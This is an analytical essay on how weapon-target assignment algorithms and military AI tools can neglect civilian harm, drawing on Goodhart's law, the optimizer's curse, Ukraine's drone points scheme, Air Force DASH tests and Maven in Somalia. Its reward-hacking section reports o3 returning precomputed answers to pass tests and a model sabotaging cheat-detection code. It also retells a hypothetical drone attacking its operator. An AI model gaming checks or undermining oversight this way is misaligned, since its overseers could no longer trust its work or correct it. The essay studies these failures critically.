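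Bogdanowicz and Patel's method starts from a finished assignment and the location of every entity in the area. It calculates the chance of killing or destroying a given number of them, in milliseconds for numbers up to eight, with an error well below 1%. The error figure describes the accuracy of the calculation when the locations are known, so it is of little use for judging the risk to civilians whom nobody has detected.

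Knowing the chance of each death toll is more useful than knowing the average. A strike certain to kill one person and a strike with a one-in-eight chance of killing eight both have an expected toll of one death. Every rule in the example treats them alike, because $h_{ij}$ is an average. A commander who knew the chance of each toll could also require, for instance, that the chance of killing more than five people stay below 1%.

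*Constrained Multi-Objective Weapon Target Assignment for Area Targets by Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm* (2019), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, minimizes collateral damage and resource use while requiring a set level of damage to the targets. The targets are cheap, reusable units that attack in swarms. The algorithm gives the decision-maker a set of Pareto-optimal plans to choose from, so the two objectives don't have to be weighted in advance. But the abstract doesn't define collateral damage, which could cover civilians, property or friendly forces.

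*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (2025) assesses the damage from attacks on an enemy's AI systems. The model doesn't assign weapons to targets, though the title could suggest that it does.

Assignment models with a term for collateral damage seem to be rare. *Current development and future prospects of multi-target assignment problem* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 463 papers and found that research shifted towards models with several objectives after 2015, though those objectives need not include protecting civilians. Its table of eight typical approaches to the static problem, published between 1958 and 2017, mentions game theory, logarithms and limits on the number of interceptors, but not civilian harm.

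Asadi Ghanbari, Mohammadnia and colleagues describe three basic models in *A Survey on Weapon Target Allocation Models and Applications*. Their list of symbols includes the value of threats, the value of defended assets and the cost of using a weapon, but nothing for civilians. They do expect assignments to comply with the rules of engagement, so a staff could handle civilian harm outside the formula.

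Both surveys concentrate on defence against incoming threats, where the omission matters less, but it also occurs in work on bombing. In *Combinatorial Optimization Model of Air Strike Packages based on Target Groups*, Cho, Lee and Jang maximize the destruction of ground targets while minimizing damage to the attacking aircraft and the cost of munitions, but include no goal concerning the people on the ground.

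This count is incomplete. Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "weapon target assignment", which could miss studies of aimpoints, such as Dillenburger's. Armed forces may also use models they have never published.

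## What stronger optimization does to an incomplete objective

Few published assignment models count civilian harm, so a better solver will usually just get better at maximizing the terms that remain. People often describe the danger with Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about British monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording. The law covers several failures that have different causes and need different repairs. Four of them matter in weapon pairing:

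| Mechanism | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A missing term | The formula omits civilian deaths, so the program accepts six more of them for 0.2 points |
| Selection of errors | Out of 100 pairings, the program picks one whose kill probability the analysts overestimated |
| An exploited simulator | A trained network scores well by triggering a flaw in a simulated radar |
| Adapting people | Two headquarters inflate their target values to get more missiles |

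### A missing term

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective must eventually leave the person who set it worse off. They describe the world by *L* attributes that the person cares about, but the person gives a program a proxy that contains only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, and adds the four together. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the program maximizes a proxy that contains only revenue and engagement. As the program raises those two at the expense of the others, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. The proxy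 can still go higher, so the program continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1 and the owner is worse off than at the start.

For the general result, let *U(s)* be the person's utility in state *s*, let *C(s)* ≤ 0 mean that resources allow the state, and let $b_k$ be the lowest value that attribute *k* can take. Suppose that for every level of utility *u* the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

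is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any *u*, any proxy and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that if $b_k$ is below *B*, complete optimization eventually drives utility to *u* or lower. The converse also holds.

The proof starts from the state with the best proxy score among all those with utility of at least *u*. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. Lowering the omitted attribute *k* a little frees resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so some other state has a higher proxy score. A program that optimizes completely must reach a score that high, and every state with such a score has utility below *u*.

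Weapon assignment meets some of the premises and not others:

| Premise | Does it hold for weapon assignment? |
|---|---|
| The person prefers more of every attribute | Yes, if the attributes are value destroyed, civilians unharmed and weapons left in stock |
| The proxy omits at least one attribute | Yes, for the standard formula |
| Giving up some of any attribute allows more of another | Often not |
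| Pushing far enough in any direction is impossible or undesirable | Yes, because stocks run out |
| An omitted attribute can fall far enough | Only as far as the number of people within reach of the weapons |
| The program optimizes one fixed proxy completely | Within one plan, but staffs revise target values between plans |

The premise that giving up one attribute yields more of another fits weapon-target pairing worst. A website can gain revenue by giving up diversity, but a force does not gain missiles by causing more civilian deaths. If the premise held, a program that had finished optimizing would have driven every omitted attribute to its minimum. In the two-target example with a clinic beside B, the standard formula selects the plan with 8 expected deaths, although another plan would cause 9. The formula leaves deaths out, so additional deaths do not in themselves raise a plan's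 score.

Finite stocks also limit how bad a single plan can be, though it can still be worse than doing nothing. If each death counts for 2 points, the plan that destroys 12.8 points and causes 8 expected deaths is worth 12.8 − 16 = −3.2. The limit applies only to a single plan, so a force that restocks and repeats the plan a hundred times can expect 800 deaths.

Stronger optimization can increase or reduce the harm, depending on where the civilians are. With the clinic beside B, the greedy rule finds the 12.6-point plan, with two expected deaths, and an exact solver finds the 12.8-point plan, with eight. If the clinic were beside A and the two targets' casualty estimates were swapped, the greedy plan would have eight expected deaths and the exact solver's plan two. So a missing term makes stronger optimization more dangerous only if higher scores tend to come with more harm. They often do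 in weapon pairing, because a larger warhead usually raises both the kill probability and the danger to people nearby, and because firing a spare weapon never lowers the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two repairs. One is to keep the program from changing anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the two-target example, this leaves only plans with no expected deaths, and the best of them fires the small weapon at A. But it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other repair is to have a person revise the proxy often. The website's owner could stop the program when all four numbers reach 5 and keep the whole gain. This works if the proxy always includes whatever matters most at that moment, and if the program wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A staff that revises its target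 values once a day may be too slow if software assigns strikes within minutes.

Another option is to search less thoroughly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on limiting optimization power for this reason. In the two-target example, choosing at random between the two best-scoring plans would cut expected deaths from eight to five. Adding the missing term, even at a weight of 0.1 points per death, would cut them to two.

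### Selection of errors

Even when the objective is complete, the pairing a program chooses can perform worse than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose every available pairing has a true kill probability of 0.60, and analysts estimate each one separately, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are too high as often as too low. If a program picks the pairing with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.68 when there are 10 pairings and 0.73 when there are 100, but the chosen pairing will still succeed 60% of the time. The gap between the estimate and the true probability grows with the number of options, and in U.S. Air Force tests software has produced many more options than human planners did.

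*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that if the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, picking the highest-rated of 3 equally good options overestimates its value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and picking from 30 overestimates it by about 2. If all the pairings use the same missile and share one mistaken figure for its accuracy, choosing among them adds no further bias, but the shared mistake remains.

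The overestimates add up across a plan. A staff that picks the best-looking of 10 such pairings for each of 20 targets will expect 13.5 successes and get 12. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes the same effect in decision trees and stresses that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. In this example no other choice would have done better, so the commander is harmed only by counting on the extra 1.5 successes.

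The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option that looks best is then more often the one that is best. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values. Their original paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations when neighbouring options were one standard deviation apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. The disappointment nearly vanishes only when the gap reaches about three standard deviations.

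Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what analysts already know about such options. In the simplest case, the corrected value is

$$\hat{v} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(e - m),$$

where *e* is the estimate, *m* is the average true value of comparable pairings, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If the true values are all equal, τ is zero and every estimate moves all the way back to the average. If σ is the same for every option, the correction lowers the forecast and leaves the ranking alone.

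When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can change the choice. Suppose comparable pairings average 0.60, with τ = 0.05. An established missile is estimated at 0.70 from many firings (σ = 0.02), and a new one at 0.75 from a handful (σ = 0.10). The corrected values are 0.69 and 0.63, so a program that used them would pick the established missile. A program that used the raw estimates would pick the new one, and over repeated choices it would tend to pick the weapons that had been tested least.

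The correction depends on how accurate *m* and τ are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian methods are sensitive to such starting assumptions, arguably more so after selection, and proposes a version that depends on them less. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* considers the Bayesian remedies often unrealistic. Both concerns apply to weapons. An analyst in 1965 who took the average from tests of new Sparrow missiles would have pulled the estimates towards 0.57, but the combat rate turned out to be 0.13. A cruder safeguard is to estimate the winning option again from fresh data. The second estimate played no part in the selection, so on average it equals the true value, 0.60.

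Adding civilian harm to the objective doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because a program that selects for low estimated harm will tend to choose pairings whose harm the staff has underestimated. Suppose 100 pairings would each kill three people on average, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The lowest estimate will be about 0.5, which is within a limit of one death. The specialists for the Hawija strike made this kind of selection when they changed the munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths, although the larger fault was that the model left out secondary explosions.

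### Learners and their simulators

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in total. Some developers use it to train a network that assigns weapons directly in simulated engagements. Zou, Shi and Song (2024), in *MOEA with adaptive operator based on reinforcement learning for weapon target assignment*, use it to guide an evolutionary search. Their network looks at a plan for intercepting missiles and picks one of three ways to alter it: swap two assignments, move one to another place in the list, or replace one at random. It estimates how much reward each alteration will eventually bring and usually takes the highest, with occasional random choices during training so that it keeps exploring. The reward for an alteration is

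$$\max(R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}},\; 0),$$

where *R* is the expected value destroyed minus the cost of the missiles. Like most assignment objectives, it has no term for civilians.

This reward has a loophole, at least in principle, because the network is not penalized for making the plan worse. In the two-target example, a swap that turns the 12.6-point plan into the 12.8-point plan earns 0.2, and swapping back earns zero. Ten alternating swaps therefore earn 1.0 and return the plan to where it started. If losses counted as negative rewards, the total would be zero. The evolutionary search around the network limits the damage because it scores plans by value destroyed and missile cost, not by the network's reward.

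A network that learns by fighting simulated battles can exploit errors in the simulator as well as gaps in the objective. Suppose a simulator records a radar as destroyed once it has been silent for a minute, and its simulated crews switch off their radars whenever a missile approaches. The network may learn to fire one cheap missile roughly toward each radar. The simulator would count a kill every time, but real radars would be switched back on a few minutes later. The error is in how the simulator represents a destroyed radar, not in the commander's aim of destroying radars.

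Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and most of the recent evidence comes from language models that write software. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on some of its programming tests. When asked to make a program run faster, the model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that learned to exploit loopholes while training on programming tasks. It then misbehaved in other settings too, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect such cheating. Telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the loopholes largely prevented this wider misbehavior.

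This is indirect evidence about weapon assignment. Zou and colleagues' network has only three possible actions, so it can't look for the answer key. The danger grows with the range of actions a learner can take and the number of flaws in its simulator.

The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. Its human operator sometimes refused permission to fire, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how trained drones behave,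 but it does show why penalizing one route to a high score may only lead a learner to another. It also assumes a learner that can attack its own side, whereas an ordinary assignment program can send weapons only to the targets on its list.

### Points for Ukraine's drone units

People also change their behaviour when they know how someone will score it. Suppose two headquarters share a stock of missiles, and a program sends each missile where the target value is highest. One headquarters raises the value of its depot from 6 to 9 and gets the missile. The other learns from this and enters 10 the following week. After a few rounds the values mainly show how badly each headquarters wants missiles, and a better solver can't work out from them how much each target matters.

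Ukraine has run something close to a large experiment with published target values. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes the "Army of Drones: Bonus" scheme, which began as a trial in 2024. Units upload videos of their strikes, and analysts in Kyiv check them and award points according to the target. The units spend these points in an online shop for drones and other equipment. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026) that nearly 95% of units that operate drones had joined by April 2026, and that the equipment adds to their normal supplies. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the more than 1.7 million points collected by National Guard units at $195 million, or about $115 a point.

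The BBC lists 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one and up to 50 for a rocket launcher. Killing a soldier first earned 2 points, then 6, and the government doubled this to 12 in autumn 2025. Reports conflict on some values. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a tank at 8 points and a drone pilot at 25 in August 2025. The full list is now secret, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) says that a drone pilot is worth twice as much as an infantryman. During 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence extended the scheme to snipers, helicopter crews and mobile air-defence teams, and added a multiplier for innovative uses of drones (*Updated e-Points system*). The latest change, which Glavcom's *Військовим збільшать винагороду в системі єБали за ураження реактивних дронів* (2026) reported on 4 December, gives five times as many points for a jet-powered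 attack drone as for an ordinary piston-engined one.

These changes alter how many points a crew earns per drone. Suppose a crew needs ten drones to destroy a tank and two to kill a soldier (invented figures). If a tank is worth 40 points and a soldier 2, destroying the tank earns 4 points per drone and killing the soldier earns 1. If the soldier's value rises to 12, killing him earns 6 points per drone, and a crew that wants points would do better to attack soldiers than the tank.

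Behaviour moved in the direction of the rewards. Euromaidan Press' *Politico: Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, says raising the reward for infantry from 2 to 6 points doubled the number killed within a month. In March 2026 the ministry counted a record 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded. But the head of the agency behind the scheme told The Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that the Russians had pulled their vehicles back from the front and begun sending small groups on foot, and that the new values were a response to this. Drone crews would have hit more infantry and fewer tanks anyway, and there is no comparable group of units outside the scheme to show how much of the change the points caused.

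Some units also looked for easy points. One soldier complained to the BBC of units that claim each other's hits or strike vehicles that are already disabled. In *Destruction rating*, the Ukrainian journalist Butusov investigated the brigade that reported the most destroyed targets in its area in December 2024. He found that it had recorded one soldier's death several times, and had counted two groups of four soldiers whose deaths the video did not show and an armoured vehicle that nobody had damaged. The brigade lost 300 points, and officials let neighbouring units check strike reports. Butusov calls these errors, made in a month when it was unclear who was in charge of verification, and still considers the brigade highly effective. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* traces another claim, that soldiers upload fake videos to earn points, to Russian propaganda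 channels.

Better checks can correct false reports, but even honest points may send drones to the wrong targets. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* describes a dispute from early 2026. Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in the Ukrainian army, argued that the points had fixed crews' attention on infantry at the front, while Russian crews hunted supply vehicles and drone teams far behind the Ukrainian lines. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer in the same brigade, agreed that such targets were valuable but blamed Russian jamming, which stops most Ukrainian drones from reaching them. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, replied that army corps commanders keep asking for strikes on infantry and that the drone forces are too small to hit both infantry and deeper targets. The drone forces' strikes landed an average of 1.44 kilometres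 beyond the front line, and infantry made up 39% of their targets, against a planned 30%.

All three explanations fit those figures. The ministry seems to have thought the points were at least part of the problem, because it planned to add a multiplier for distance, which it said was meant to cut off Russian supplies and destroy drone crews (hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026)). Such frequent revision resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second repair, and it may be working. An expert on Russian warfare at the Institute for the Study of War, quoted by Low (2026), thinks the updates have pushed units towards harder targets.

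The scheme also rewards restraint. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. The reported point values include no deduction for harming civilians. Two U.S. Army lawyers argue in Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the video requirement can still support the law of war, since it leaves a record investigators can examine. They concede that a unit might strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points and might not submit the video of a questionable attack.

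Such gaps could carry over into AI models, since the ministry says it already uses the verified strike data to train them. If units submit mainly the strikes that earn points, the training data will contain many successful attacks on targets worth many points and few mistakes.

### When a better search does less harm

An exact solver for the standard formula compares the plans that the data and constraints allow and returns the one with the highest score. It uses no simulator whose flaws it could exploit, and misleading people would not raise its score. Once it has proved that no plan scores higher, more computing power cannot improve the result. Bertsimas and Paskov can already reach this limit on a laptop for many very large problems. Any further optimization pressure would have to come from changes such as longer lists of weapons and targets, or learners with more freedom to act.

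A wider search can also spare civilians. Suppose the true harm of each available plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 deaths, and a program knows these figures accurately. The expected deaths from the plan it selects depend on how harm relates to the score:

| Plans compared | The program minimizes harm | The formula omits harm, which is unrelated to the score | The formula omits harm, which always rises with the score |
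|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 5 | 9.7 |

Going from 3 plans to 30 removes almost all the harm in the first case, makes no difference in the second and adds more than two deaths in the third. Real objectives fall between these extremes, because a program that accounts for harm must also achieve a military aim. The earlier warehouse and depot example included both aims, and planning the two strikes together cut the expected deaths from 10 to 3.

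## Evidence from tests and wars

A wider search spares civilians only if the tool's ranking takes them into account. The makers of military software publish little about how it ranks options, so outsiders have to rely on demonstrations, press releases about experiments, and reports of strikes that went wrong.

### What is public about current tools

According to CSIS, Maven Smart System includes an algorithm that can "propose and rank candidate assets for a given strike", meaning the aircraft or launchers that could carry it out. CSIS also says the interface gives users information about civilian populations in the area, and press reports describe no-strike zones marked on its maps. The algorithm may rank assets by criteria other than those shown in public demonstrations (time to strike, distance and fuel).

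A program can show civilians on a map without counting them when it ranks weapons. For the invented command post, sorting by time to strike puts the artillery first, with three expected deaths, then the large bomb, with six, and the small missiles last, with one. Marking the clinic across the road as a no-strike zone would not change this order, because no option aims at the clinic. The order would change only if the program removed options whose effects reach the clinic or subtracted expected deaths from the score. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have said publicly whether Maven does either.

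American military staffs have software that lets them estimate a weapon's effect and its danger to civilians together. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes one such tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, in its report for the 2025 fiscal year. Users locate a target on an image, calculate kill probabilities with the standard weaponeering program, measure the coordinates and estimate collateral damage in one workflow. Staffs can therefore have both the kill probability and the harm estimate before anyone assigns an aircraft. A ranking program could use the harm estimate as a term in its objective or as a limit, provided someone connected it to the tool and kept a separate estimate for each weapon.

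The published measures of Maven's success are about speed and staffing, not whether the weapons suited the targets. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before.

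Newer products go further into planning. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covers software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own. *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026) describes a tool from the Californian company Smack Technologies that is meant to help commanders decide which targets to strike and in what order. The company's chief executive, Andy Markoff, served in Mosul in 2016 with a Marine unit that never had enough munitions, and he repeatedly had to judge whether a target was worth one. This is the dynamic assignment problem, in which saving a weapon for later can score better than firing it. Such a tool might recommend holding fire in order to save ammunition, so it would spare civilians only when doing so also served that aim.

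### Matching weapons to targets in DASH-2

The most detailed public evidence on automated pairing comes from a series of U.S. Air Force tests called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in summer 2025, tested "match effectors", the Air Force's term for finding the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this without help and then had two weeks to build software for it. In the final trials, evaluators compared crews working alone with crews using the software.

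The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds. In an hour, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

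Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans were not viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather. The two accounts are compatible if the crews also made many mistakes. The Air Force published no error rate for people in DASH-2, so "on par" could mean that the crews and the software both made few errors or that both made many.

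The error in the infrared example seems to come from a missing term. Suppose a heat-seeking missile has a kill probability of 0.9 in clear weather and 0.3 under cloud, while a radar-guided one has 0.7 in both. A program that always uses the clear-weather figure picks the heat-seeking missile on a cloudy day and loses 0.4 in kill probability. A faster search would not fix this. If the program did account for cloud but had the wrong forecast, the cause would be faulty data instead. The general said the software "didn't factor in" the weather, which suggests an omission. He drew the same lesson in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025): "You've got to make sure that all the right factors are included."

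This supports part of the thesis about automated pairing. Well-meaning developers left a relevant factor out of a pairing tool, which made its recommendations worse. But they had only two weeks, and the general expected a real system to take longer and include more checks. The omission also concerned military effect, and experienced crews notice that kind of omission because the weapon would miss. If a tool left out harm to civilians, the weapon could still destroy its target while killing the family next door, so evaluators would catch the omission only if they were checking for it.

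### What "viable" meant in DASH-3

In autumn 2025, DASH-3 tested the next step, which was to build a whole plan around a chosen weapon. For a bomber, this could mean adding refuelling, jamming, surveillance and a route past air defences. The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans. The tools took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for the people.

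Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified stand-ins for the real weapons data and about 20 pages of new documents. People forgot details in these that the software retained. The company behind the best tool had cleaned the data beforehand and converted the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

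The 97% also describes only the best tool. Suppose seven tools each produce viable plans 90% of the time, and evaluators score 30 plans from each (invented figures). The highest of the seven scores will average about 97%, even though every tool's true rate is 90%. This selection effect could explain a few percentage points of the result, but not the gap between 97% and 48%. The best software probably did outperform the people in the test on problems of this kind.

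None of the public documents defines "viable", so it is harder to say what the software beat them at. According to a solicitation for this type of experiment, reposted by BidNet Direct, evaluators would assess the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Ohlund lists the factors the tools considered as risk, fuel, time constraints, the mix of forces and routes. Neither list includes civilian harm. Evaluators may have counted it under "correctness" or "risk", and may have rejected plans that endangered civilians. But a plan could be viable in the ordinary sense, with enough fuel, the right escorts and a weapon that works, and still use a bomb that kills six people where a missile would kill one.

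The test did not fully include weather either. Henley explains that the simulation could not integrate it, so organizers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls weather a key focus of DASH-3, and may be referring to these announcements. Either way, the high score is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error the general described after DASH-2.

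The Air Force's design includes a place for legal limits. In a solicitation for weapon matching, also reposted by BidNet Direct, the Air Force asks for software that finds which units or weapons "can and may achieve a particular effect" and ranks them. "May" suggests permission as well as ability, and the software must also relate weapons to "operational limits". The output is a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked. A tool could therefore show a commander that either the large bomb or the small missiles would be more likely to succeed while the other would be expected to kill fewer civilians, and let the commander choose. Whether any tool did so is not public.

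Which attacks the software approves depends partly on when it checks permission. The Air Force divides battle management into 13 decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) explains that one of them determines whether an object should become a target, and a later one picks the weapon. SIGNAL Media describes the earlier decision as working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. If the software checks permission only then, it can approve an attack on the command post before anyone knows whether the weapon will kill six civilians or one. A later estimate of civilian harm for each weapon would prevent this, and so would a strict reading of "may" in the matching step.

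An earlier notice, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), asks for software that rates plans by mission utility, cost, and upside and downside risk. Downside risk could include civilian deaths or only lost aircraft. To test which meaning a developer had adopted, evaluators could give the tool two weapons with the same kill probability, cost and arrival time but different expected civilian deaths. If the tool ranked them equally, civilian harm would not be in its objective. If evaluators then gave the more harmful weapon a slightly higher kill probability, they could measure how many deaths the tool's ranking would allow in exchange for the gain.

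### Later rounds

In May 2026, at the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), the Air Force linked tools for three of the decisions: what can be done to a target, which weapon suits it, and what support the attack needs. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, a captain recalls needing 50 minutes to an hour for one task without the software and finishing five or six in that time with it. The article gives no figure for viability. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends mirrored previous successes.

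An accuracy figure for the whole chain would be more informative than one for a single tool, because errors can accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Errors also pass from one tool to the next, so if the first tool misidentifies a building, the second can match a suitable weapon to the wrong target.

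The U.S. Air Force's notice *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026) tentatively scheduled another round for July 2026. The latest results were announced on 8 September, according to Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while crews were working. This comes closer to testing legal constraints, because the tools may have to remove an option that the rules allowed a few minutes earlier. The article does not report how often they did so or how accurate they were. So the public record includes a high score for producing workable plans, but none for choosing the less harmful of two workable weapons.

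### One strike with three explanations

Reports from wars have the opposite weakness. They describe harm to civilians in detail but reveal little about the software, and the same harm can have quite different causes. In the two-target example, the large weapon at B, next to a clinic, was expected to kill eight people. The same strike can come about in three ways:

| Explanation | What happened | What would have prevented the strike | Records that would show it |
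|---|---|---|---|
| Missing term | The formula did not count deaths | A weight or limit on deaths | The formula and the ranked options |
| Faulty data | The limit was five deaths, but the database listed the clinic as closed, so the estimate was zero | A correct entry for the clinic | The estimate, with the date and source of each fact |
| Deliberate policy | Staff knew about the clinic, and the commander had set the limit at ten deaths | A different order | The order and the name of the person who approved it |

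In all three cases the program recommends the plan that scores 12.8, and the strike leaves the same crater. An investigator with access to the program could tell the cases apart by running it again. If correcting the facts changes the recommendation to one the commander would have wanted, the data were at fault. If the facts were right, the investigator asks what else the people responsible had wanted the program to take into account, adds it and runs the program again. A changed recommendation then suggests that the objective was missing a term. If they had wanted nothing more and had accepted the eight deaths, the result reflected their policy, whether or not that policy was lawful.

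Testing one correction at a time can mislead an investigator when there are two faults. Suppose the formula leaves out deaths and the database lists the clinic as closed. Correcting only the database doesn't change the recommendation, because the formula still leaves out the people inside. Adding only a limit on deaths doesn't change it either, because the estimate of deaths is still zero. The recommendation changes only when the investigator makes both corrections together.

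The explanation for an omission can also change over time. A developer may leave out civilian harm by mistake, but the omission becomes deliberate once an official learns of it and keeps using the tool unchanged.

### Early Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a joint investigation of Maven's early use in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The investigation draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. At that stage, Maven used computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in drone video but did not choose weapons.

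Shabibi finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, to which the last row adds a simple division:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
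| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The rest came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but a difference that large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

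Policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened its requirement of near certainty that the target of a strike there was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the danger of each one without any software. Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and considers it almost impossible to isolate the effect of AI, because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used it.

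The official count of casualties was much lower. According to The Intercept (2020), U.S. Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of its operations in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed by an airstrike near El Buur in April 2018. The command's own documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. A Pentagon investigation of the El Buur strike, described by the Pulitzer Center (2023), confirmed the two deaths. In response to Shabibi's investigation, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians. The Intercept's article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

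The looser rules applied in Somalia for about eight months in 2017 before Maven arrived in December, which allows a partial test of the two explanations. If civilian deaths per strike rose during those months and stayed level after December, the change in rules is the better explanation. If they rose only after Maven arrived, the software becomes a more plausible cause. Eight months may include too few strikes to tell. A list of which strikes used Maven, with the rules that applied to each, would settle the question.

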